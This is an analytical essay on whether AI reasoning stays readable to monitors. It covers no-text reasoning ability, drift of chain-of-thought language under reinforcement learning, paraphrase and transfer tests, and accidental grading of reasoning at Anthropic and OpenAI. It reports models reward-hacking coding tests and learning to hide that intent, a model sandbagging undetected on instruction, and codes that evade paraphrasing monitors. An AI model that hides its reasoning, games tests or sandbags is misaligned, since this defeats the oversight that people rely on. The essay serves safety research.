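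Developers also have selfish reasons to keep the text. It helps them see why a model misread an instruction, build filters against misuse, and collect worked solutions for training other models. Customers use it to correct their prompts. A model that reasons in neuralese could translate its reasoning into words on request, but the translation would come from the same model being checked.

The comparison people sometimes make with human thinking doesn't settle much. A chess grandmaster often sees a good move before putting it into words, but may need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers.

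### What competition would do

If opaque reasoning turned out to be cheaper, competition could push companies to adopt it even if they would all prefer that nobody used it. For example, a readable model might need 10,000 tokens for a task at $10 per million tokens, or 10 cents, while an opaque rival might need 2,000 tokens at $20 per million, or 4 cents. A company that insisted on the readable model would have to charge more, accept a lower profit, or offer less reasoning for the same money. Its rivals could spend the difference on better models.

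The extra 6 cents is a monitorability tax, the cost of keeping reasoning easy to monitor. Some evidence suggests the tax is real. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. Looping also saves money. According to Understanding AI, 100 layers run twice might reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers while using less memory.

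But companies don't always take the fastest route. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards, and that it now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. This is evidence against the claim that competition leaves no room for caution, but it is weaker evidence that a company would permanently give up a cheaper architecture, because a delay is temporary. OpenAI also later released GPT-6.2 Astra, although the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

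An agreement would considerably weaken the competition argument, because a company does not fall behind its rivals by refusing a design that they refuse too. The three dismissed researchers had been pressing for industry-wide commitments of this sort. But each company would need a way to check that the others were complying, and a rival's architecture is usually a trade secret.

### Where the two camps part

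Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that experiments or company decisions can answer:

- How long a task can a model complete without writing anything, and does that length grow when the architecture stays the same? Growth would favour Pachocki's explanation over one based on design choices alone.
- Does the language of the chain of thought drift as reinforcement learning continues, or does pretraining on human text hold it in place?
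- Can developers keep pressure off the text when they train the same network's answers and messages, and can models learn to control what they write?
- How much more does readable reasoning cost for the same quality of work?
- Will developers stop at a small amount of looping, or go on to designs in which long reasoning never has to become words?

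## Does training make models better at thinking without text?

Pretraining gives a network direct practice at thinking without text. Suppose a file of code contains the line "assert area(17, 24) == 408", which checks that a function multiplies correctly. A model learning to predict this file has to come up with "408" without first working out 17 × 24 in writing. Most tokens are easier to predict, but a large collection of text contains many like this one, and training rewards the network for giving each a higher probability.

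Reasoning RL rewards correct answers that follow a chain of thought. The network can always write down intermediate results, so training does little to teach it to work without them. But a long chain consists of many single forward passes, and a network that gets better at each pass might also get better at answering immediately. Reasoning RL therefore probably improves no-CoT ability somewhat, but less than it improves ability with text.

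The evidence on whether training makes models better at thinking without text depends on what each comparison holds fixed. Testing one base model before and after post-training keeps the architecture and pretraining the same. Comparing different sizes within a family keeps the data and methods roughly the same. Successive commercial models differ in almost everything, so comparing them is the hardest to learn from, but they matter most for safety.

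### One base model, before and after

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) gave 25 openly available models a puzzle similar to the shuffled cups. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the model gets a list of swaps and has to give the final order. In one condition, it wrote down the contents of all the boxes after each swap, and in another it had to answer immediately. There are 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time.

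Xin tested five sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each size, Xin tested both the base model and the post-trained model with its thinking mode switched off.

| Qwen3 size (parameters) | Two swaps, no text, base | Two swaps, no text, post-trained | 24 swaps, with text, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 31% | 23% | 45% |
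| 4 billion | 37% | 46% | 85% |
| 8 billion | 34% | 45% | 69% |
| 14 billion | 51% | 58% | 99.7% |

Post-training raised average accuracy without text from 31% to 36%. Each figure is based on 300 problems. The gains at 0.6 and 8 billion parameters are unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain at 14 billion easily could be. The gain at 4 billion and the drop at 1.7 billion are borderline. Post-training also gives models more practice at giving only an answer when told to, which may explain part of the gain. On problems with four or more swaps, every model's accuracy without text was close to what guessing would give, both before and after post-training.

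On this puzzle, post-training did little to improve no-CoT ability. But this result isn't quite a test of reasoning RL, because Alibaba trained these smaller models mainly by distillation from its larger ones, according to the Qwen3 technical report. A long run of reinforcement learning on a much bigger model might have a different effect.

In an evaluation published in December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not noticeably reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time. This is only indirect evidence about how well models can reason without a chain of thought, because a model can learn to solve problems without written steps and still write them.

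Xin also tried to follow single models through pretraining, using saved intermediate versions of OLMo 2. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 3% of the two-swap problems without text after 1.9 trillion tokens, 5% after 2.9 trillion, and 22% in its final form. Most of the improvement came at the end, but the final stage of training used a lot of mathematical material, so the jump may have come from the kind of data rather than the amount.

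### Why larger models can follow their steps more

According to the rest of Xin's title, larger models follow their written steps more, "independent of post-training". That seems to contradict the claim that better models need text less.

Xin measured how far an answer depends on the written steps by changing one of them. Suppose the boxes contain A B C D. Swapping boxes 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and then swapping boxes 2 and 3 gives B C A D. Xin would replace the written order after the first swap with a wrong but possible one, such as D A C B, and let the model continue. A model that works from the text will then answer D C A B, while one that ignores the text and tracks the boxes internally will answer B C A D.

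The smallest Qwen3 models followed the false order in 16% to 18% of cases, and the largest did so in 97% to 100%. The share also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 (from 27% to 98%) and Meta's Llama 3 (from 7% to 73%). In Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters, post-training shifted the share by less than three percentage points, counting only problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the point of the change.

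Much of the rise with model size reflects greater competence, since small models often lost track of the order instead of thinking independently of their text. The smallest Qwen3 base model returned to the true order in only 4% of cases, and in 77% it gave an order that matched neither the text nor the truth. Among answers that matched one or the other, it followed the text about 80% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the largest model. Xin's restriction to problems with correct earlier steps partly addresses the difference in competence, and the trend survives it. However, a model still has to get the remaining swaps right for its answer to count as following the text, and larger models are better at that too.

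Xin shows that models of up to 14 billion parameters could not solve this puzzle without relying on the written steps once it had four swaps, and that they almost never silently corrected a false step.

This is compatible with rising no-CoT ability because the two findings concern different problems. Without text, post-trained Qwen3's accuracy on two swaps rose from 9% to 58% as model size increased. A model that can do two swaps internally no longer needs text for them, but still needs it for 24. As models improve, we would expect them to use text more reliably on problems they can't solve internally, and to depend on it less on problems they have become able to solve internally. Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually for this reason. The same explanation fits a finding by Lanham and colleagues (2023), which Xin cites, that larger models often depend less on their chains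 of thought in ordinary tasks.

The failure at four swaps also doesn't show that the architecture makes text necessary for that many. A network could combine swaps 1 and 2 while also combining swaps 3 and 4, then combine the two results. This method handles 24 swaps in only five rounds, and the largest Qwen3 model in the study has 40 layers, so it probably had enough depth but hadn't learned the method. A long enough list would need more rounds than any fixed number of layers allows, consistent with Li and colleagues' proof, but better training could raise the limit well beyond four swaps.

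### What OpenAI found across its own models

OpenAI's lifecycle study covers much more capable models, from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia. The researchers examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on text from other models.

OpenAI linked no-CoT reasoning to lower perplexity and some architectural changes, and linked reinforcement learning and model-generated text to the other proxy, the model's control over its chain of thought. This fits the expectation that pretraining improves thinking without text more than reasoning RL does. But OpenAI's summary gives the direction of each effect without its size, and it doesn't rule out a modest effect of reinforcement learning on no-CoT ability alongside a large one from pretraining.

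The effects of perplexity and architecture are also hard to separate. Perplexity measures how well pretraining worked, and a better architecture can make it work better. Suppose a company adds layers to its next model and also improves its data. Perplexity falls and no-CoT ability rises, so the two are correlated, but the extra layers might have caused most of the rise in ability. To find out, the company would have to train one model with the new layers and the old data, and another with the old layers and the new data.

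Korbak is an author alongside Pachocki, which slightly reduces the worry that OpenAI favours the answer that suits it. Korbak did the work before OpenAI dismissed him, and he has since criticised the company's direction.

No-CoT ability is also an imperfect proxy, because a model that could answer a hard question immediately may still write out reasoning that a monitor can read.

### Prediction error as a measure of thinking without text

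For a text of n tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. If L is 0.91, the model gave the right token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%, in a typical case (the geometric mean).

OpenAI published scores for its base models on its own internal code in a post proposing the measure as a shared industry standard. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models score below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. The typical per-token probability rises only from 37% to 47% across this range, but these probabilities multiply over a text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a 100-token passage e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable.

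OpenAI notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable but doesn't lower perplexity. This is because when perplexity is measured, the model predicts each token from the preceding text, without writing any reasoning in between. Perplexity therefore already measures what a model can do without writing, averaged over all the tokens in the text.

It's a rough test, though, because most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in a thousand takes reasoning, like the "408" above, and a new model raises its probability on those tokens from 10% to 50%. Log-perplexity falls by ln(5)/1,000, or about 0.0016. That change would not show up in a figure with two decimals, even though the model had become far better at predicting the tokens that take reasoning. A visible fall in perplexity could also come entirely from easier tokens.

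### Minutes of mathematics without writing

A more direct measure is the no-CoT time horizon. Experimenters collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and make the model answer immediately. They then fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes. The horizon is h, because the chance at t = h is one half, and b describes how quickly success falls as problems get longer. A horizon is not a length at which the model is reliable. With h = 30 and b = 1, the model would solve 80% of problems that take 7.5 minutes and 20% of those that take two hours.

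Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published estimates of this kind for mathematics in December 2025. The longest horizon was about 3.5 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and he found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 guessed how long the problems would take humans, so the trend is probably more reliable than the 3.5-minute estimate.

In another post that month, Greenblatt reported that recent models solved more problems without a chain of thought when the prompt repeated the question or contained meaningless filler. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had found no such benefit from a row of dots. Extra tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, and later models have evidently learned to use some of that capacity.

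OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's models, which generally rises from one model to the next. One commentator read the figure for Astra as about 30 minutes, where the earlier trend had suggested five to nine. On Greenblatt's trend, a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 that doubles every nine months would have reached about 7.2 minutes by Astra, a little over nine months later. Greenblatt and AISI may have used different problems and different estimates of human time, so the ratio between 30 and 7.2 is only a rough comparison.

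AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate, meaning that some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data. This is a bigger problem for tests without text than for tests with it, because a model can recall an answer in a single pass. Suppose a test has 100 half-hour problems, and the model can work out the answers to a quarter of such problems without text. If it has memorised the answers to 40 of them, it gets those 40 and a quarter of the other 60, for a total of 55, so its horizon appears to be more than half an hour. With a chain of thought, it might have solved most of the 40 without having memorised them.

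AISI also had little time to run its tests. OpenAI does not offer the public a version of Astra that answers without reasoning, so outsiders can't easily repeat the measurement. The thirty-minute figure is best treated as provisional, though even ten minutes would be slightly above Greenblatt's trend.

### The years when prediction barely improved

According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's perplexity graph, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI introduced reasoning RL and greatly expanded it. If no-CoT ability did not improve during that period, that would favour pretraining as the main cause of gains in that ability. If it did improve, either something else contributed or perplexity does not capture everything pretraining achieved.

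The horizon probably rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. At Greenblatt's rate, it would have grown about thirteenfold in the 33 months between them, and AISI's estimates for OpenAI's models also rise over time. The rise is an inference, because Greenblatt's trend combines the best models from several companies and needn't hold for each company's models.

Reasoning RL could explain the rise, but there are at least two other possible explanations. One is that companies may have added more mathematics to the later stages of pretraining, as happened with OLMo 2. That could improve a model's mathematical ability a lot while barely affecting how well it predicts OpenAI's internal code.

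The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a passage into 300 tokens and a model's average error is 0.91 per token, or 273 in total. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 280 tokens and a new model has the same total error, its average rises to 0.975. The new model looks worse although it predicts the passage equally well, so the change could hide real progress. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, also worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data to test on.

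The events of 2026 fit OpenAI's account better. Perplexity fell quickly, and AISI then found a jump in no-CoT ability. But Astra also runs some of its layers more than once, a kind of architectural change that can raise no-CoT ability, so we can't tell from the timing how much pretraining contributed.

Microsoft has made possible a better test of whether perplexity largely determines no-CoT ability. With OpenAI's permission, it measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, which uses the same tokenizer. If the hypothesis is right, the two models should have similar horizons without text despite coming from different companies. A large difference would point to architecture, post-training or the choice of data.

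### Which ability is growing faster

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's models almost certainly improved faster at thinking with text than without it. thezvi attributes nearly all of their progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, whose main advantage is thinking at length in writing. Xin's results show the same pattern across model sizes. The largest Qwen3 model solved nearly every 24-swap problem with text, but only 58% of two-swap problems without it.

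In 2026 the order may have reversed, with ability without text growing faster. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, against 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a moderate step, while AISI's no-CoT estimate jumped far above its earlier trend. Index points don't convert into minutes, so one can't calculate the two growth rates from these figures. Astra is also unusually strong in mathematics, where Lee gives it 170, compared with 164 in software engineering, so a no-CoT test in another subject might show a smaller jump. It is more likely than not that OpenAI's latest models improved faster without text in mathematics, but whether they did in other subjects is an open question.

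A model's ability without text can reach a dangerous level even if its ability with text grows faster. Suppose its horizon without text starts at 4 minutes and doubles every nine months, while its horizon with text starts at 5 hours and doubles every six. After three years, the horizon without text is 64 minutes and the horizon with text is 320 hours. The ratio has grown from 75 to 300, but the amount of thinking that nobody can read has also grown sixteenfold.

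For some harms, only the level of no-CoT ability matters. Deliberately failing a test, for example, takes roughly the same amount of thought however capable the model is at other things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected when told to, and that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Each rise in no-CoT ability increases the number of tasks where evasion is a risk.

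For other harms, the gap also matters, because the model has an opponent. An AI trying to break into a well-defended network without revealing its plan is limited to 64 minutes' worth of unread reasoning. The defenders can use models that reason in text for the equivalent of 320 hours to find the weak points first. If the gap narrows, this advantage shrinks, even if the level hasn't changed. A narrow gap also makes readable reasoning easier to give up, because a company that drops the text loses less of its model's ability.

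## Does the text stay readable as reinforcement learning continues?

Reasoning RL gives every token in an attempt the same credit. In its simplest form, the training procedure moves the network's weights in the direction

A × Σ ∇ ln π(cₜ | q, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability the model gave to each token cₜ of its chain of thought, ∇ stands for the change in weights that raises this probability fastest, and A is how much better the attempt scored than an average attempt at the same problem. When an attempt succeeds, A is positive and all its tokens become more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the success.

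Suppose a model normally writes "wait" before it checks its work, but in one attempt it writes "disclaim" instead. If the attempt succeeds, training makes "disclaim" slightly more likely at such moments. The effects of lucky and unlucky uses should cancel on average, but they never cancel exactly over a finite number of attempts, and the reward doesn't favor a return to "wait". OpenAI lists this kind of random drift among the ways reinforcement learning could make models harder to monitor.

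A strange word can also become useful. If the model regularly writes "disclaim" before it checks its work, it can learn to treat the word as a signal to start checking. Training then reinforces the word because it helps produce right answers. Length limits also push the model away from ordinary English, which takes more tokens than its content requires.

Schulz argues in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) that two things restrain the drift away from readable text. First, developers typically penalize a model when its token probabilities move far from where they were before reinforcement learning. Second, the model also has to write answers that people understand, so maintaining a separate language for its reasoning would be inefficient. This second restraint is weaker in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number.

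The penalty discourages strange words more effectively than strange meanings. Each possible next token adds p ln(p/p₀) to it, where p₀ is the token's probability before reinforcement learning and p is its probability now. If the probability of "disclaim" at some point in the text rises from one in 100,000 to one in ten, it adds 0.1 × ln 10,000, or about 0.92. If "wait" keeps the same probability but the model now uses it to mean "subtract the last two numbers", that word adds nothing, though the text after it may still have a low probability under the original model. Schulz warns that the penalty could therefore encourage hidden meanings in ordinary-looking sentences.

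### Drift in DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the precursor of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, rewarding only correct answers and a simple format. In January 2025, it reported that the model had become a strong reasoner but that its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages.

For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable worked solutions. During reinforcement learning, it then added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance.

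Text that mixes English and Chinese is inconvenient to read, but someone who knows both languages can follow it. R1-Zero is therefore evidence that a model's language habits drift, but at most weak evidence that models develop private codes. DeepSeek's language reward addresses only the mixing of languages. If 95 of 100 words are English, the reward is 0.95 even if the model uses those words with nonstandard meanings.

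The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 looked more like a private code. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published transcripts in which o3 strung together words such as "disclaim", "synergy" and "illusions" in places where no ordinary reading fits. Schulz describes its language as a distinct dialect. But OpenAI's later models became more legible, according to the *Thinkish* essay.

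Other evidence from 2025 was also mostly reassuring. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues reported high legibility scores, although their judge was another AI model, which may understand text that a person would not. In October, Schulz concluded that nobody had shown significant encoded reasoning in a model that had not been instructed or trained to encode it.

### Shorthand, filler and private meanings

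Strange text may be shorthand, filler or a private code, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone. For the task 17 × 24, "340, 68, 408" is terse, but anyone who knows the task can follow it. "Hmm, hmm, hmm" may carry no information. In the cafeteria problem from the first section, "blue, blue tray, 9" relied on a meaning of "blue" private to the model. When o3 wrote "disclaim", the word might have been an abbreviated thought, an empty habit, or a term with a private use.

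Experimenters can change the text and see what happens to the model's performance. In clean cases, one would expect these results:

| Type of text | Paraphrase it | Replace it with equally many dots | Let another capable model continue from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse shorthand | Little loss | Large loss | Helps the other model |
| Meaningless filler | Little loss | Little loss | Doesn't help |
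| Private meanings | Large loss | Large loss | Doesn't help |

Some models use even meaningless tokens, such as dots, for parallel computation, so the number of dots matters. Deleting filler could lower performance even if the filler carried no information.

Fabien Roger found no sign that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought use words with private meanings. Training the model to use paraphrased versions of its chains of thought did not degrade its performance. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, at least for that model and the problems he used.

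A paraphraser can expose a hidden code only if its rewording removes the code. A paraphraser from the same family of models might understand the code and carry its meaning into the new wording. Models can also learn codes that survive rewording. Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues trained two models to exchange hidden information through a paraphraser meant to stop them, and with enough training the models succeeded. The test is therefore more informative if the model has never trained with the paraphraser.

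Paraphrasing also can't help people follow reasoning that relies on concepts no human has. Schulz calls this "alien reasoning" and compares the reader to a layperson faced with a proof in abstract mathematics. A paraphrase could preserve such reasoning, and another strong model might continue it, but a human reader still wouldn't understand it. Schulz expects this problem only at very high levels of capability.

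In December 2025, OpenAI researchers Guan, Wang and colleagues described in *Monitoring Monitorability* a run in which they rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. At first the chains mainly became much shorter. After their length settled, monitorability kept falling, and the model began to write single words such as "Weasel" in place of reasoning. These words were probably filler. The researchers think a hidden code is unlikely but could not fully rule it out. Swapping "Weasel" for other words would test this directly.

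### Having another model continue the reasoning

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) ran a transfer test on 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They cut each chain at many points, gave the part before each cut to a much smaller model, and recorded whether it could finish the problem. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school admission tests, and they compared the models only on problems that all 12 had solved.

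A model's transfer score is the average accuracy of the small models over all the cuts. If the small models solve 20% of the problems after reading a quarter of each chain, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the score is 50%. A high score means the text becomes helpful early in the chain.

| Model | Accuracy | Transfer rank (of 12) | Length rank (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
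| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning 32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 models but second to last in transfer. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer, and conclude that the best reasoners tend to write text less useful to weaker models.

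The evidence for such a general rule is weak. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tie for third in accuracy and rank first and third in transfer. The correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be due to chance. The models also differ in size, data and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Models that write more tend to transfer better, but length doesn't fully explain the transfer ranking. When the researchers adjusted for length, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. They also checked whether some chains score well only because they mention the answer early. The ranking was again similar when they used only the text before the answer first appeared, with an average correlation of 0.84.

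GPT-OSS-120B's low score is consistent with terse writing, because its chains are fairly short and repeat themselves less than those of any other model in the study. They may leave out steps that a strong reader can fill in but a one-billion-parameter model can't. The score would also be low if the model used words with private meanings. If the text is merely terse, stronger readers should do well where the small ones fail.

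Roytburg and colleagues tried stronger readers and got similar rankings. But rankings can't settle this question, because a stronger reader might do far better on every model's chains, including GPT-OSS-120B's, and leave the order unchanged. Settling it would require comparing the stronger reader's accuracy with and without the chain, ideally on problems that reader can't solve alone.

### Monitorability before and after reinforcement learning

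Guan and colleagues followed o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model for programming, through reinforcement learning by testing early versions of each. They measured monitorability, so odd wording lowered a model's score only if it hid something the monitor was looking for.

Their 13 evaluations use three methods to establish what the monitor should find. Some add a hint or other information to the question and measure whether it changes the model's behaviour. Others use mathematics and physics problems that, as far as experts know, can be solved in only a few ways, and the monitor looks for signs of one of them. In one failure, the model seemed to use the Chinese remainder theorem, but its text was so confused that the theorem was hard to recognise. The third group includes programming tasks that cannot be solved honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

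The score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of relevant cases that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that tosses a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything gets 0. For questions with added hints, the researchers adjust both rates, since a model may give the hinted answer without having used the hint.

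They chose this score because it doesn't depend on how often the model cheats, which can change during training. If a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating runs and 99% of honest runs, its g-mean² is always 0.98. The more common F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of alarms that are correct, would be 0.99 if the model cheated in half its runs but only 0.66 if it cheated in one run in a hundred. By F1, a model that learned to cheat less would seem harder to monitor.

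In both training runs, average monitorability rose considerably at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a marked dip midway through the Codex Max run. It largely rose and fell with the length of the chains of thought, as longer chains gave the monitor more text to examine.

o3's score fell on three artificial tests. Two were sets of questions with hints, where o3 had also begun to write less. The third gave the model a reason to fail a test of dangerous knowledge on purpose. By the end of training, that reason had almost no effect on o3's answers, so there was little left to detect and the score mostly reflected noise. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a filter for such cases when they released most of the datasets in April with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*.

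These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning quickly makes the text unreadable, though they cover only two runs. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, and the researchers acknowledge that it may share quirks of language with the models it monitored. This is a serious limitation for judging legibility, because if o3 and GPT-5 had picked up the same dialect, the score could stay high even when people could no longer follow the text.

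### What GPT-6 Astra changed

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was significantly harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Longer chains are usually easier to monitor, but the gap between the models at equal lengths suggests that Astra's score didn't fall merely because it wrote less.

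In a passage that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, OpenAI said the decrease occurred because the text contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. Astra's language may not have drifted, since a chain of thought can omit a misdeed and still be in clear English. Understanding AI connects the problem with Astra's repeated layers, which could make the text sparser without changing what any word means.

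OpenAI found in its lifecycle study that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes. This may also have contributed, because a model with more control could leave out a misdeed and still write clearly.

The monitorability chapter of OpenAI's system card for Astra has sections on ordinary conditions, control over the chain of thought and attempts to evade a monitor, but none specifically on legibility. Roytburg and colleagues' March 2026 transfer scores relate more directly to readability, but they cover open models from 2025. It is therefore unclear how much, if at all, the language of the leading 2026 models has drifted.

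Outsiders could learn more by testing whether other companies' models can continue Astra's chains of thought, but they rarely have access to the full text. Roytburg and colleagues left out closed models because the companies release only summaries of the models' reasoning. Exame reports that, for a time, OpenAI asked even AISI to process full chains of thought only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare, and warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

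## Pressure on the text, and models' control over it

The wording of a chain of thought can drift even when developers reward only the final answer. They change it much more directly when they score the text itself. Suppose a grader, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought c and gives it a score G(c). The total reward is then

R(q, a) + λ G(c),

where λ sets how much the text counts. Training now favours chains that please the grader, whatever the model goes on to do. A grader that should mark only the answer can apply the same direct pressure if it sees the chain of thought, because what it reads there may sway its mark.

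Training can put indirect pressure on the chain of thought even if no one grades it. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training that changes one can also change the other. For example, if developers penalize answers that talk about breaking a rule, the model may become less likely to write about breaking rules anywhere, including in its reasoning. Redwood Research notes that researchers have observed this kind of spillover from answers to reasoning.

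Spillover should be worse in a model that doesn't keep its thinking separate from its answers. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put much less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He suspects this is largely because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, and sometimes think in the answer, where training does put pressure on the text. Pachocki is concerned for a similar reason about models that mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs.

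A model can also inherit the effects of pressure on its predecessors. Companies train new models partly to imitate text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model learned to leave something out of its reasoning, the new one may learn the same omission, even if nobody graded the new model's chains of thought.

### Penalizing a model for thinking about cheating

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker published the founding experiment on direct pressure. They were training a reasoning model to complete partly finished code so that it passed all its tests. The model alternated between written reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. During training, it found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all the training environments. An older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and was very good at catching these cheats, much better than a monitor that saw only the actions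 and outputs.

Researchers have tried making the monitor part of the reward, penalizing the model for thinking about cheating. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi quotes their conclusion that such a penalty may improve performance in the short run, but it doesn't eliminate all the misbehaviour and can cause the model to hide its intent.

Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can train it to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes the tests 10% of the time and a cheating attempt passes 90% of the time. Passing earns 1 point, and a monitor subtracts 1 point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. On average, honest work then earns 0.1 points, open cheating earns −0.1, and cheating without mentioning it earns 0.9. The penalty does discourage open cheating, but once the model happens to cheat silently a few times, training will strongly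 favour doing so. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, silent cheating would have no advantage, so the danger is greatest on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

The model can cheat here without writing about it because tampering with a badly designed test takes little thought. If the model needed to write in order to form a plan, penalizing the written plan would also make the plan harder to form. Redwood expects that training against the text mostly changes how likely a model is to write down thoughts it could have had anyway, and does less to improve its ability to think without text.

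The OpenAI researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure on frontier models' chains of thought. OpenAI adopted a policy against grading chains of thought directly.

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

Keeping graders away from the text has proved hard. Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought to the reward function during training. Redwood Research, drawing on Anthropic's documents, reports that the same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. An earlier, separate error had exposed under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's chains, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

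Exposure to a reward function sets an upper limit on how much pressure the chain of thought is under, because a reward function that checks nothing but a program's test results gives the same reward whatever the chain contains. Redwood suggests testing for pressure by changing the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt alone, and seeing whether the reward changes.

Redwood thinks Anthropic could have caught the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain a chain of thought, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood adds that readable reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, which made little use of it when arguing that its models were safe.

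In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure. In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed a similar mistake. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen chains of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found the problem only after building an automated system to search its training runs. Outsiders could hardly have worked it out from the models' behaviour, since OpenAI itself hadn't known.

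To look for damage, OpenAI compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that couldn't, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. It also checked the models' monitorability scores, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that there was no clear loss of monitorability, but that it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

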